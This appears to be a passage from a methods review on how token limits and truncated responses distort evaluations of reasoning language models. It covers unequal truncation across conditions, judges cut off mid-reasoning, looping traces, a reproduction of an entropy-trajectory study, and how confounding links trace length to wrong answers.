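| 1,024 | 75.1% | 73.6% |
| 2,048 | 75.1% | 86.0% |

A researcher who tested only at 512 tokens would conclude that thinking lowers the score by 21 points, but at 2,048 tokens it raises the score by 11. The 512-token result is useful for choosing a mode under that limit, but not for judging whether reasoning improves answers.

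A token limit can also hide much of a benefit without reversing it. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested teams of models on a cooperative game about a bomb, using the newer Qwen-3.8-Flash. The teams succeeded in 20.4% of games with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. Judging by the capped result alone, thinking would seem to add about 10 percentage points instead of 39. Truncation may not explain the whole gap between the capped and uncapped results, because the capped teams also took more wrong actions than teams with thinking off.

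### Does partial reasoning mislead a model?

Truncating a trace can leave the model without an answer. If the model still answers, the unfinished reasoning could lead it to a worse answer than it would have given without reasoning.

In *Broken Chains* (2026), Su, Purushothaman and colleagues suggest that reasoning can make a model less accurate than answering directly when tokens are limited. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on mathematics problems. They measured how many tokens each model used without a limit, then set limits between 10% and 70% of that number. At 50%, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 53% right when told to answer directly and only 17% when it reasoned as usual. At 10%, Gemini 3 Flash got 67% right with direct answers and 17% with reasoning. Grok 4.1 was the exception, getting 83% right with reasoning at the 10% limit.

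We would expect these results if partial reasoning misled the models, but also if the models ran out of tokens before writing an answer. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need to know how many responses were truncated and how accurate the models were when they did answer. The paper doesn't report truncation rates or describe a step that made models answer when they reached the limit. It offers misleading reasoning as a hypothesis, but missing answers could explain the whole gap.

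The limits also differed between conditions, because each was a share of the tokens the model used in that condition. Half the tokens of a direct answer is probably far fewer than half the tokens of a full trace, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a model gets the same number of tokens in both conditions. Grok's result is also puzzling. Grok may need few of the tokens it normally writes, or the limit may not have restricted its reasoning in the same way. Truncation rates would also help distinguish between these explanations.

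A better design stops the trace at a chosen point and then gives the model separate room to answer. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-8B and several other models, stopping traces at points between 10% and 90% of their full length. Accuracy was generally higher when they stopped the trace later. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) stopped the traces of a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 halfway and asked for an answer. The model still solved about three quarters of the problems it had solved with full traces, and nearly half of them with only the first quarter of the trace.

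These findings make it unlikely that partial reasoning is usually harmful, but they don't settle the question, because they compare shorter traces with longer ones rather than with no trace. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues also found that models stopped early on hard problems often kept reasoning in the answer, which could become up to ten times longer than normal. So a model that appears to answer from a tenth of its reasoning may have done much more in the answer itself.

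*The Coupling Tax* compares a partial trace with none in one test. The researchers let Qwen3-8B think for 256 tokens about each GSM8K problem, then gave it the partial trace and up to 256 more tokens to answer with thinking off. It got 67.6% right, compared with 87.0% when it answered with thinking off from the start. The thinking could not use up the tokens set aside for the answer, so this looks like good evidence that partial reasoning does harm.

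But the token counts suggest that the model may have done worse after a partial trace because it skipped the working in its answer, not because the trace misled it. The two stages together used 263 tokens on average, and the trace alone took about 255. That leaves around eight for the answer, so the model apparently gave a number straight away. With thinking off from the start, it used 147 tokens. That setting removes only the separate trace, and the model can still work through the problem in its answer.

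The same problem affects *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), which made models give a final answer when they reached the limit, whether thinking was on or off. Models were still more accurate with thinking off for the same number of tokens, so lost answers aren't the only reason thinking does badly under tight limits. This result doesn't establish that partial traces mislead, because a model with thinking off can write a whole short solution in the tokens a thinking model spends starting a long one.

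The prompt alone can also affect accuracy. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested models on questions about images and video with the thinking-mode prompt but an empty trace, so they did no thinking. Several models whose prompt differs between modes were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate this way than with thinking off. A good test of whether reasoning misleads a model would therefore compare a partial trace with an empty one, with the same prompt and the same room for working in the answer.

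### Which way the bias runs

With no token limit, a model's error rate would be (1 − *u*)*e* + *uh*, where *u* is the truncation rate, *e* is the error rate among finished responses and *h* is the error rate the truncated responses would have had if they had finished. Each way of counting unfinished responses gives an error rate that differs from this one by a simple expression.

| Unfinished responses | Recorded error rate | Recorded rate minus the rate with no limit |
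|---|---|---|
| Count as not wrong | (1 − *u*)*e* | −*uh*, so never too high |
| Count as wrong | (1 − *u*)*e* + *u* | *u*(1 − *h*), so never too low |
| Left out | *e* | *u*(*e* − *h*), so too low if truncated responses would have had more errors |

Thinking usually raises *u*, so the limit makes thinking look better than it is if unfinished responses count as not wrong, and worse if they count as wrong. Leaving them out usually favours thinking, because hard questions have longer traces and drop out more often. Extracting answers from truncated text gives a result between the extremes, depending on the extraction rule.

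The size of the bias depends on *h* as well as *u*. Jo's model nearly always gave the wrong answer, so counting unfinished responses as not wrong was close to the worst possible choice. With a truncation rate of 31/105 and *h* at about 90%, it makes the error rate about 26 points too low, whereas counting them as wrong would have made it only about 3 points too high. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B is nearly always right if it can finish, so counting unfinished responses as wrong is the worse choice. Its accuracy with thinking on reached 93.1% at 2,048 tokens, and crediting only the responses that finished within 512 tokens would understate that by 56 points.

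An error of that size is easy to notice when researchers know roughly what score to expect. Qwen3-8B normally scores about 92% on GSM8K, but Verma once measured 27.2% and found that thinking had been on by mistake and the traces were hitting the token limit. The error in Jo's first result was harder to catch, because thinking could plausibly help with a trick question.

The same rule applies to other outcomes. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one model reviewed another's solutions. In an early run, a limit on tokens per minute cut off the reviews of 29% of problems. These reviews came back empty, and the software recorded each one as an acceptance, which would have made the reviewer look more lenient than it was. The researchers shortened the reviewer's input and regenerated every review.

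When rerunning isn't possible, researchers can score all the truncated responses one way, then the other. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) did this in a study of whether models follow a stated scoring rule. Some replies had hit the 256-token limit, so the researchers scored them all as refusals to answer, then all as wrong. Every model's average score was below zero either way, so the study's conclusion didn't depend on the choice. The two error rates always differ by *u*. In Jo's first run, they would have been about 30 points apart, too wide a gap to conclude much about a six-point effect.

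## Experiments in which one condition lost more responses than another

When a study compares a model with thinking on and off, truncation is likely to remove more responses from the thinking condition, because thinking makes responses longer. Even with a limit of 32,768 tokens, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports truncation rates on AIME of 6.8% to 11.4% for reasoning models and 0.3% to 6.8% for the others. Conditions that seem unrelated to length can also change how many responses finish.

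In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) asked whether a model solves more competition mathematics problems if the prompt includes a related problem. They discarded a six-condition pilot in which the token limit cut off 49.6% of the answers. The truncation rate was 50% to 53% when the prompt included another problem and 38.6% when it didn't.

In the condition that supplied the best possible match, accuracy was 63.6% over all answers and 82.9% over the complete ones. Just over half of the answers were truncated, so nearly half of the truncated ones must have been marked correct. The gap would have been wider if they had all been marked wrong.

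The pilot could easily have led to a false conclusion. MathNet, the source of the problems, had reported that three models did worse with retrieved problems in the prompt than without them. Under a tight token limit, extra text in the prompt could produce the same result just by making responses longer, without harming the reasoning. We don't know whether this happened in the MathNet study.

### Why equal losses do less damage

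Counting truncated responses as wrong lowers accuracy by *u*(1 − *h*), where *u* is again the truncation rate and *h* is the error rate those responses would have had with no limit. If two conditions have the same *u* and *h*, both scores fall by the same amount and the difference between them is still correct. If the conditions have different truncation rates, the difference between their scores is usually wrong.

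In this invented example, two conditions are equally accurate with no limit, and 60% of the truncated responses in each would have been correct.

| | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no limit | 80% | 80% |
| Truncation rate | 20% | 40% |
| Accuracy, truncated responses count as wrong | 68% | 56% |
| Finished-only accuracy | 85% | 93% |

Condition B looks 12 points worse by one measure and 8 points better by the other. If both conditions had lost 30% of their responses, both would have scored 62% over all responses and 89% over the finished ones. The comparison would then have been right, even though every score would still have been wrong.

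Medical researchers have the same worry about patients who drop out of trials. *Rationale, design and methods of the Study of Work and Pain (SWAP)*, the protocol for a trial of work advice for people with muscle and joint pain, warns that dropout can bias a comparison, particularly if it is unequal between the two groups. The hardest case is when outcomes are missing not at random, meaning that whether an outcome is missing depends on its value, even after allowing for everything the researchers recorded. Hazewinkel, Tilling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trial arm outcome variance difference after dropout* that no statistical test can determine whether this is the case.

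Researchers who study language models can often collect the missing outcomes by raising the token limit, whereas medical researchers can't collect them once a patient has left a trial.

### Equal truncation with little left to measure

Rashid and Kellis raised the token limit several times, stopping at 32,768 tokens. Truncation fell from 80% to 50% and then to 31%. In the final run, DeepSeek-v4-flash attempted 210 problems in each of three conditions: with no other problem in the prompt, with a problem that used similar words but a different method, and with a truly related problem and its solution. Truncation was between 30.5% and 31.4% in all three conditions.

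Accuracy was also about the same in all three conditions, at 67% to 70%. When the related problem and its solution were provided, 10 answers that were wrong without help became right, and 13 that were right became wrong.

This comparison is much fairer than the pilot, but it is weak evidence about whether related problems help a model reason. The model finished 127 problems in all three conditions and got 97.6% to 100% of those right. With no other problem in the prompt, it finished 146 answers and got 144 right. A related problem could therefore raise the score only by helping the model finish, and the steady truncation rate suggests that it didn't. A related problem might still help on the harder problems with a larger token limit.

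Conditions with equal truncation rates can also lose different problems. The model finished 144 to 146 problems in each condition but only 127 in all of them, so each condition included 17 to 19 problems that were missing from at least one other. Restricting the analysis to the 127 shared problems fixes this but drops problems on which help might have mattered most.

A difference in truncation rates can explain less of an accuracy gap than it seems to. The model scored 80.0% on problems from well-known competitions and 67.8% on the rest. Rashid and Kellis link this gap to a lower truncation rate on the well-known problems, 26.7% against 31.1%, but that accounts for only about 4 of the 12 points. Most of the rest comes from two truncated answers that the grader marked correct. There were only 30 well-known problems, so each answer was worth about 3 points.

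### When the judge runs out of tokens

Many studies use a language model to grade responses or choose between them, and this judge also has a token limit. In another part of their study, Rashid and Kellis gave judges a problem and ten candidates and asked which candidate called for the same technique. In one version of the prompt, they told the judge to work through all ten before stating its choice.

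With this prompt, GLM-5.2 hit the token limit in the middle of its reasoning in 63.3% of 2,000 responses. The software still extracted a valid choice from these unfinished responses. The reasoning would have contained many candidate numbers, so presumably the software picked up one of those. If so, the recorded choice depended partly on where the limit cut off the reasoning.

This is harder to catch than an empty response, because the data look complete. It can also bias a comparison even when every response being judged has finished. If one condition produces longer or more difficult responses, the judge may need more tokens to assess them and so get cut off more often.

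Rashid and Kellis excluded all of GLM-5.2's step-by-step verdicts. They tested on 30 problems a prompt that asked for brief reasoning, but never used it in a full run. DeepSeek-v4-flash was no better as a judge, and on one problem it was still reasoning after 24,000 tokens without having returned anything. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked only for a number, had truncation rates of 0.1% to 0.9%.

The exclusion was right, but it left only one judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with usable step-by-step verdicts. Step-by-step prompting roughly doubled the improvement from Gemini on lightly disguised problems and roughly halved it on heavily disguised ones, a pattern that may be specific to that judge.

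### Empty answers in a control experiment

In *The Copy Ceiling*, O'Hare (2026) tested a system that adds text from a knowledge base to a model's prompt. To find out whether the content of that text matters, O'Hare gave Qwen3.8-27B either the correct text or one of several altered or irrelevant versions. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 5.

The first run had a limit of 1,536 tokens for the trace and answer together. O'Hare later repeated it with 4,096 tokens and allowed one retry at 8,192 if the answer was empty. These are the shares of 56 questions that got no answer:

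| Text added to the prompt | First run | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 42.9% | 5.4% |
| Correct text, shuffled | 35.7% | 5.4% |
| Correct text, key names masked | 41.1% | 3.6% |
| Irrelevant text | 50.0% | 3.6% |

A question drops out of the comparison if the model fails to answer it under either condition. In the first run, the model answered 32 questions with the correct text and 28 with irrelevant text, but only 23 under both conditions. On those 23, answers given with the correct text scored 0.39 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.87. In the rerun, the advantage was 0.15 points on 53 questions, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.45. Neither run establishes that the text's content matters.

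The intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the drop, so these results don't show that truncation inflated the first estimate. A simple check would be to calculate the rerun's advantage on the original 23 questions. If it was still close to 0.39, the questions that remained under the low limit were probably unrepresentative. If it was close to 0.15, the change probably came from the new answers and not from the choice of questions.

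O'Hare suggests that a longer or noisier prompt leads to a longer trace. That would fit the high loss rate with irrelevant text, but the shuffled text had the lowest rate, and O'Hare doesn't claim a pattern. Researchers can't safely guess from the prompts which condition will lose more responses, so they have to count the lost responses in each condition.

O'Hare's main experiment compared the full system with the same model on its own. With a limit of 1,536 tokens, 42 of the 234 responses came back empty, which affected 28 of the 117 questions. O'Hare reran both responses to each affected question at 4,096 tokens, so that every comparison used the same limit on both sides, and dropped three questions that still lacked an answer. The system scored 0.27 points higher on the remaining 114. This difference measures the quality of the answers people would receive when the system returns one.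 O'Hare notes that returning nothing on 17.9% of first attempts is itself a failure.

### Forcing an answer at the limit

Some researchers avoid missing answers by making the model answer when it reaches the token limit. Unequal truncation is still a problem, because the condition that reaches the limit more often has more answers given after incomplete reasoning.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*. They compared GRPO, a common training method that rewards correct answers, with their own method, PRDO, which aims to make a model's confidence more useful for deciding which answers to accept. For a test with thinking on, they wanted a token limit that would let 90% of traces finish, but even their maximum of 2,048 was too low. They used that maximum, and when a trace reached it, their software inserted an answer marker and recorded the probability the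 model gave to each option.

Qwen3-0.6B reached the token limit more often after PRDO than after GRPO. When it checked proposed answers to GSM8K problems, the rate was 25.7% after PRDO and 12.5% after GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the rates were 41.9% and 35.5%. Gao and colleagues did not conclude which method was better, because the comparison reflected both the quality of the confidence estimates and the truncation rate.

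PRDO kept its advantage on MMLU-Pro even though more of its traces were incomplete. Truncation could have helped or hurt its confidence score, since the aim is to be less confident in wrong answers than in right ones. A model interrupted on a hard question may give every option a similar probability, and if its answer is wrong, that low confidence improves its score. We therefore don't think the real advantage must be at least as large as the measured one, though that would be a reasonable guess for accuracy.

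The same problem arose in a follow-up that limited traces to 256 or 320 tokens, depending on the task. Gao and colleagues trained models to answer after either their own traces or traces from the original, untrained model. Only one of eight tests favoured the models' own traces, and in that test 46.5% of traces reached the limit in the own-trace condition, compared with 73.0% in the other. They say they can't tell whether the traces used in training or the difference in truncation produced the result.

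In both cases, the training changed how often traces reached the limit. Researchers would need a higher limit to find out whether PRDO produces better confidence after complete reasoning.

### Traces that stop early

Raising the token limit helps only if the limit is what stopped the response. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned small reasoning models, training them further on chemistry questions. Most fine-tuning data sets contain answers but no reasoning traces, and they wanted to know whether models trained on such data would keep reasoning.

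Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, often left traces unfinished. The prompt, trace and answer together were limited to 32,768 tokens. For three versions of the training data, the table gives separate figures for all unfinished traces and for those that reached the limit.

| Training data | Chemistry, unfinished | Chemistry, reached limit | GSM8K, unfinished | GSM8K, reached limit |
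|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 41.8% | 39.8% | 55.1% | 0.4% |
| Answers with an empty trace | 39.1% | 37.1% | 19.9% | 0.0% |
| Answers with traces by GPT-5-mini | 77.7% | 12.1% | 78.9% | 0.0% |

After training on answers only, the model left many traces unfinished on both tests. On chemistry questions, it usually ran out of tokens, so a larger limit might let it finish some of those traces. A larger limit wouldn't help on GSM8K, where the model almost always produced the end-of-response token in the middle of its trace.

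The stop reason would record these early stops as natural endings, so a researcher who counted only responses that hit the limit would report a truncation rate of 0.4% on GSM8K and miss almost all of the unfinished traces. To catch them, researchers also need to check that each trace has its closing marker and that an answer follows.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from traces that stopped early. Olmo-3-7B solved 96.5% of the GSM8K problems before fine-tuning and 41.4% afterwards. The fine-tuned model completed 44.9% of its traces, and 92.2% of those were correct. That accounts for the full 41.4%, so none of the unfinished traces gave a correct answer. The 92.2% may overstate how well the model would have done on the other problems had it finished, since those may be harder.

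Excluding unfinished traces from this study would remove its main finding, because fine-tuning made the model stop finishing them. Excluding empty traces can also hide an effect of training. After training on answers with an empty trace, Qwen3-8B left its trace empty on every chemistry question, while its accuracy rose from 28.9% to 54.1%. The training would look successful if only the answers were evaluated, but it left no traces to study on these questions.

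### Loops and long reasoning

A trace that reaches the limit may also have stopped making progress long before. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven small open models on six sets of programming tasks with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. For some models on some of the harder sets, more than half of the responses used every token on the trace and gave no answer.

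Within the Qwen3 family, models ran out of tokens less often on every set of tasks as their size rose from 8 to 14 to 32 billion parameters. A study that compared only the finished traces of these models would therefore include more hard tasks for the larger ones.

To find loops, Twist and colleagues took the last 64 characters of each trace and looked for the nearest earlier occurrence of the same characters. The distance between the two was the length of one cycle of a possible loop. They then worked backwards to see how far the repetition went, and counted it as a loop if it covered at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. A 500-character passage would have to appear four times, and a 1,000-character passage three times.

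By this measure, 94% of the traces that reached the limit ended in a loop. The share was 85% to 100% for most models but only 62% for Olmo-3-7B, so a fair number of Olmo's traces may still have been making progress when the limit stopped them.

Twist and colleagues also report that 99% of traces that passed 16,000 tokens and still led to an answer contained no loop. Their method detects only repetition that continues to the end of the trace, so it would miss a loop if the model recovered and reached an answer. The figure would therefore be close to 100% even if models often escaped from loops.

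The study also didn't test a larger limit, so some of the looping traces might have finished with more tokens, though we doubt that many would have. The models always generated the most likely next token, so there was no random variation to break a repeating pattern. A larger limit would mostly have produced more repetition, so it makes sense to treat looping as a finding about the model.

Twist and colleagues also tried ending the trace at a set point and making the model answer with the remaining tokens. A well-chosen stopping point raised the accuracy of CodeReason-7B, an NVIDIA model trained for programming, by almost 20 percentage points on average. Another NVIDIA model, OpenReason-7B, did best with no trace. The researchers chose each stopping point after seeing the results, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. Forced answers help measure what a model can still solve, but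 they don't fix the data for a study of trace length, because the researcher decides where the longest traces end.

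## A reproduction that tested truncation as the explanation

When Jo raised the token limit, most of the apparent benefit of thinking disappeared. An independent researcher ran the same kind of test in September 2026 while reproducing a study of how a model's uncertainty changes as it reasons. One result remained after most of the truncation was gone, even though it had looked very much like a product of truncation.

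### Measuring uncertainty along a trace

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, looked for a low-compute way to tell from a single trace whether its answer is likely to be right. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with no separate thinking mode, worked through GSM8K word problems step by step under a limit of 512 tokens. Zhao's software then split each trace into steps. From the end of each step, the model continued the text five times, with some randomness and at most 150 tokens each time. The software extracted a number from each continuation and treated it as that continuation's answer.

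If the five answers agree, the model has more or less settled on an answer. Zhao measured how much they disagree with entropy. If *p*<sub>*k*</sub>(*a*) is the share of continuations after step *k* that give the answer *a*, the entropy at that step is

*H*<sub>*k*</sub> = −Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *p*<sub>*k*</sub>(*a*) ln *p*<sub>*k*</sub>(*a*)

This is 0 when all five answers are the same and about 1.61 when all five differ. Zhao used the series of entropies in two ways:

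- **Shape:** does entropy ever rise from one step to the next? A trace passes if *H*<sub>*k*+1</sub> ≤ *H*<sub>*k*</sub> + 0.01 at every step, so entropy may stay level.
- **Magnitude:** how far does entropy fall in total? For a trace whose last step is *n*, the drop is *D* = *H*<sub>0</sub> − *H*<sub>*n*</sub>.

In this invented example, two traces have the same magnitude but different shapes.

| After step | Trace A, five answers | Entropy | Trace B, five answers | Entropy |
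|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 12, 15, 18, 20 | 1.33 | 12, 12, 15, 18, 20 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 15, 18 | 0.95 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 15 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 15 | 0.50 | 12, 12, 12, 15, 18 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 0 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 0 |

Entropy drops by 1.33 in both, but trace B fails the shape test because its entropy rises after step 2.

On 300 GSM8K problems, traces that passed the shape test were right 68.8% of the time, and the others 46.8%. The total drop's rank correlation with correctness, which measures how consistently the two rise together on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.06, indistinguishable from zero. Zhao concluded that shape predicts correctness but the size of the drop doesn't.

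The evidence for this conclusion is broader on shape than on magnitude. Zhao confirmed the shape result on all of GSM8K, on MATH-500 (a set of 500 problems from MATH) and with a second model, but reported the magnitude result only for the first 300 problems. In that run, the model got 63.0% right, compared with about 89.5% on the full GSM8K test. A random sample of 300 problems would almost never differ that much, so something else about the run was probably different.

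### Shape held up, magnitude depended on the setting

The researcher who reproduced the study publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before running the main experiments. The plan covered four models on all 1,319 GSM8K problems and all of MATH-500, for a total of 7,276 records. Three of the models were ordinary, including Zhao's Qwen model. The fourth was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

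The shape result replicated. Qwen's traces were more accurate when they passed the shape test, by 9.6 points on GSM8K and 27.5 points on MATH-500. The test was useless for the reasoning model, because only 17 of its GSM8K traces and 3 of its MATH-500 traces passed. Counting the rises in entropy worked better, since traces with more rises were wrong more often for every model on both sets of problems.

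The magnitude result was less consistent. These are the rank correlations between the total drop and correctness:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.018 | +0.414 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.030 | +0.163 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.126 | +0.370 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +0.459 | +0.379 |

Zhao published a magnitude result only for Qwen on GSM8K, and the reproduction agrees with it. The other figures don't contradict anything Zhao measured, but they suggest that the general claim was too broad, unless something in the experiment created the correlations.

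### How truncation could have created the correlation

The reproduction's 600-token limit cut off 36.0% of Qwen's traces on MATH-500. This truncation could produce a positive correlation even if the size of the drop were unrelated to the quality of the reasoning.

A trace that stops partway has often not settled on an answer. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured a similar kind of entropy in three other models. It tended to stay high and then fall abruptly, about a third of the way through the trace on easy problems and just past the middle on hard ones. A limit that stops a trace before the fall leaves the final entropy high, so the total drop is small.

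The limit also mostly cuts off traces on harder problems, which tend to be longer. When the researcher ran the same 500 problems twice with different amounts of randomness, the limit cut off roughly 225 traces each time, and 195 problems had their traces cut off in both runs. So small drops would be concentrated on hard problems, which the model mostly gets wrong anyway.

Suppose entropy starts at 1.33 on every problem. On easy problems, the model finishes its trace, entropy falls to 0, and 80% of the answers are right. On hard problems, the token limit stops the trace when entropy is 0.95, and 20% of the answers are right. Entropy drops by 1.33 on the easy problems and 0.38 on the hard ones, so the size of the drop predicts correctness well. If the hard traces had finished, their entropy might also have fallen to 0. Every drop would then be 1.33, and the correlation between entropy drop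 and correctness would disappear, even if the model still got most of the hard problems wrong.

The correlation could also be real. For one of their models, Xu and colleagues found accuracy was below 20% before the abrupt fall in entropy and above 60% after it. A model that never settles on an answer, however many tokens it has, is probably more likely to be wrong. Both explanations fit a correlation of +0.414, but a higher token limit should help distinguish them, because the correlation should shrink towards zero if truncation is responsible.

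### The rerun at 1,280 tokens

When the researcher generated Qwen's MATH-500 traces at four token limits, the truncation rate was 45.0% at 512 tokens, 36.0% at 600, 3.2% at 1,280 and 0.4% at 4,096. The median length was 470 to 472 tokens at the first three limits. A median stays accurate as long as the limit cuts off fewer than half of the traces, so a stable median does not show that truncation is rare.

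The researcher then repeated the full Qwen experiment on MATH-500 with a limit of 1,280 tokens and left the other settings alone.

| Token limit | Truncation rate | Correlation of drop with correctness, 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 36.0% | +0.342 to +0.489 | 50.5% |
| 1,280 | 3.2% | +0.423 to +0.568 | 50.5% |

The reproduction removed more than 90% of the truncation, and the correlation did not shrink. The new interval lies entirely above the original estimate of +0.414. The old and new intervals overlap, so the results don't establish that the correlation grew, but they are strong evidence that truncation was not its main cause.

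The two runs used freshly generated traces, and their answers matched on only 47.6% of problems. A second run at 600 tokens would have shown how much the correlation varies between runs with the same settings. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which examines how researchers label training problems by difficulty, includes a check of this kind. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced truncation from 9.6% to 3.2%. The sets of problems selected at the two limits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.90, meaning 90% of the problems in either set were in both. Two runs at the same limit had a similarity of 0.88, so raising the limit changed the selection no more than repeating the run at the same limit did.

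A test like this also needs evidence that the old limit was cutting something off and that the new one cuts off less. In *Harness or Model?* (2026), a study of coding agents, the researchers suspected that the way their software shortened tool outputs affected costs. They compared a maximum of 100,000 bytes with one of 30,000 on 12 tasks, saw no clear change, and at first ruled the explanation out. They later withdrew that conclusion. The results were too noisy to distinguish a moderate saving from a moderate increase. The logs also kept only 2,000-character previews of the outputs, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any output had reached the lower maximum. The reproduction of Zhao's study doesn't have this second problem, because the researcher measured the truncation rate at both limits.

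### Why magnitude might matter on harder problems

If truncation isn't the cause, the difference between GSM8K and MATH-500 needs another explanation. The researcher's other analyses suggest that the model's uncertainty at the end of the trace is what matters. The researcher compared measures by AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a random correct trace above a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. For Qwen on MATH-500, final entropy alone scored 0.771, the total drop 0.738, the number of rises 0.690 and the pass-or-fail shape test 0.569.

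On GSM8K, final entropy scored 0.606 and the total drop only 0.486. The drop is the starting entropy minus the final entropy, so it is large if the model ends up certain or starts out very uncertain. Ending up certain is a good sign, but starting out very uncertain may just mean that the problem is hard. The two effects seem to cancel out on GSM8K, whereas on MATH-500 the final entropy is informative enough to outweigh the starting entropy.

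*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support using a different measure of uncertainty. The study tracked five small models' uncertainty token by token on GSM8K and a set of logic puzzles, and found that uncertainty fell more steeply in traces that led to correct answers. Missing answers can't account for the pattern because the study excluded responses without a final answer, about 10% of the total for each of two reasoning models. But a steeper slope doesn't necessarily mean a larger total drop, and the study also forced some of the reasoning models' unfinished traces to end.

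### Where truncation remains a possible explanation

The rerun covered one model on one set of problems, so it is weak evidence about DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for which truncation was much worse. In a sample of 50 MATH-500 problems, only about 40% of this model's traces fit within 600 tokens, and 22% still didn't finish with a limit of 4,096. Most traces were either short or very long, with 22 of the 50 finishing in under 750 tokens and 11 running past 4,000. Some of those 11 may have been stuck in loops, in which case a higher limit wouldn't help much. The correlation of +0.379 for this model could still be largely due to truncation.

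Zhao didn't report a truncation rate either. The omission probably doesn't matter for the magnitude result, since Zhao's GSM8K traces averaged 235 tokens, well below the limit of 512. But in the reproduction, a 512-token limit cut off about 45% of Qwen's traces on MATH-500, with the same rate at the lower temperature Zhao used. Zhao's shape result on MATH-500 may therefore include many unfinished traces. The result would probably hold at a higher limit, because in the rerun at 1,280 tokens the advantage of traces that passed the shape test fell only from 27.5 to 25.4 points.

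The method's other token limit, 150 tokens for each continuation, raises a more serious doubt. The researcher left it unchanged in the rerun because longer continuations would change what the entropy measures. Two accuracy figures suggest that this limit matters. Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 was 50.5% at both trace limits, although far more traces finished at the higher one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got only 34.0% on GSM8K, which the researcher attributes to the 600-token trace limit. But in a 50-problem sample, that limit cut off at most 18% of the model's GSM8K traces. Even if all of those counted as wrong, only about 40% of the finished traces would have been right, which is very low for a reasoning model on school-level problems.

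The likely reason is how the reproduction scored answers. It graded the most common answer among the five continuations from the last step that produced any, rather than the answer in the trace itself. A finished trace already ends with its answer, so the model usually had nothing to add after the last step, and the software fell back on the step before. This happened in 65 of the 67 finished Qwen traces that the researcher examined in full. The software also allowed at most eight steps per trace and merged everything after the seventh into the last one. So for a long trace, the five continuations started after the seventh step and had 150 tokens to cover all the remaining work.

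Many of the continuations presumably ran out of tokens before finishing. The software would still have recorded answers for them, because it extracted one from almost every non-empty continuation. Answers taken from unfinished working are likely to be wrong and to differ from each other, so long traces would again have high final entropy, small entropy drops and low accuracy. The researcher set out to test this same mechanism, but here it would result from a token limit that the rerun didn't change.

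As a check, the researcher graded the answer in the trace itself for 100 of Qwen's MATH-500 traces, and the correlation fell only from +0.350 to +0.315. So the scoring rule doesn't explain much of the correlation, at least in this sample. But the entropies still came from the 150-token continuations, so they may partly reflect how much work was left when the continuations began. Repeating the experiment with continuations long enough to finish would show how much of the correlation depends on the 150-token limit.

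## Longer traces and wrong answers

Many studies find that longer traces end in wrong answers more often than shorter ones. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found this on two sets of graduate-level questions, GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark.

Some researchers conclude that extra reasoning does harm. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), says accuracy rises with trace length and then declines, and calls the excess reasoning "overthinking". *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) links the longer wrong traces of Qwen3-8B on three sets of mathematics problems to "excessive reasoning".

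Longer traces may cause more wrong answers, but difficulty is a confounder. Harder problems could lead to both longer traces and more wrong answers, even if length did no harm. A token limit can also cut off the longest traces before they reach an answer, so they are scored as wrong however good the reasoning was.

### Two questions where length has no effect

In this invented example, a model answers an easy question and a hard question 100 times each. It usually writes short traces on the easy question and long ones on the hard question.

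| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 72 of 80 correct (90%) | 18 of 20 correct (90%) |
| Hard question | 6 of 20 correct (30%) | 24 of 80 correct (30%) |
| Both together | 78 of 100 correct (78%) | 42 of 100 correct (42%) |

On each question, long and short traces are equally accurate. Pooling the two questions makes short traces look 36 percentage points more accurate and gives a correlation of −0.37 between length and correctness, but only because most of the long traces are answers to the hard question.

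Pooling several models can have the same effect if the less accurate models also produce longer traces. *U-Space* pooled three models, and on one benchmark the trace lengths formed two clusters because the models' typical trace lengths differed.

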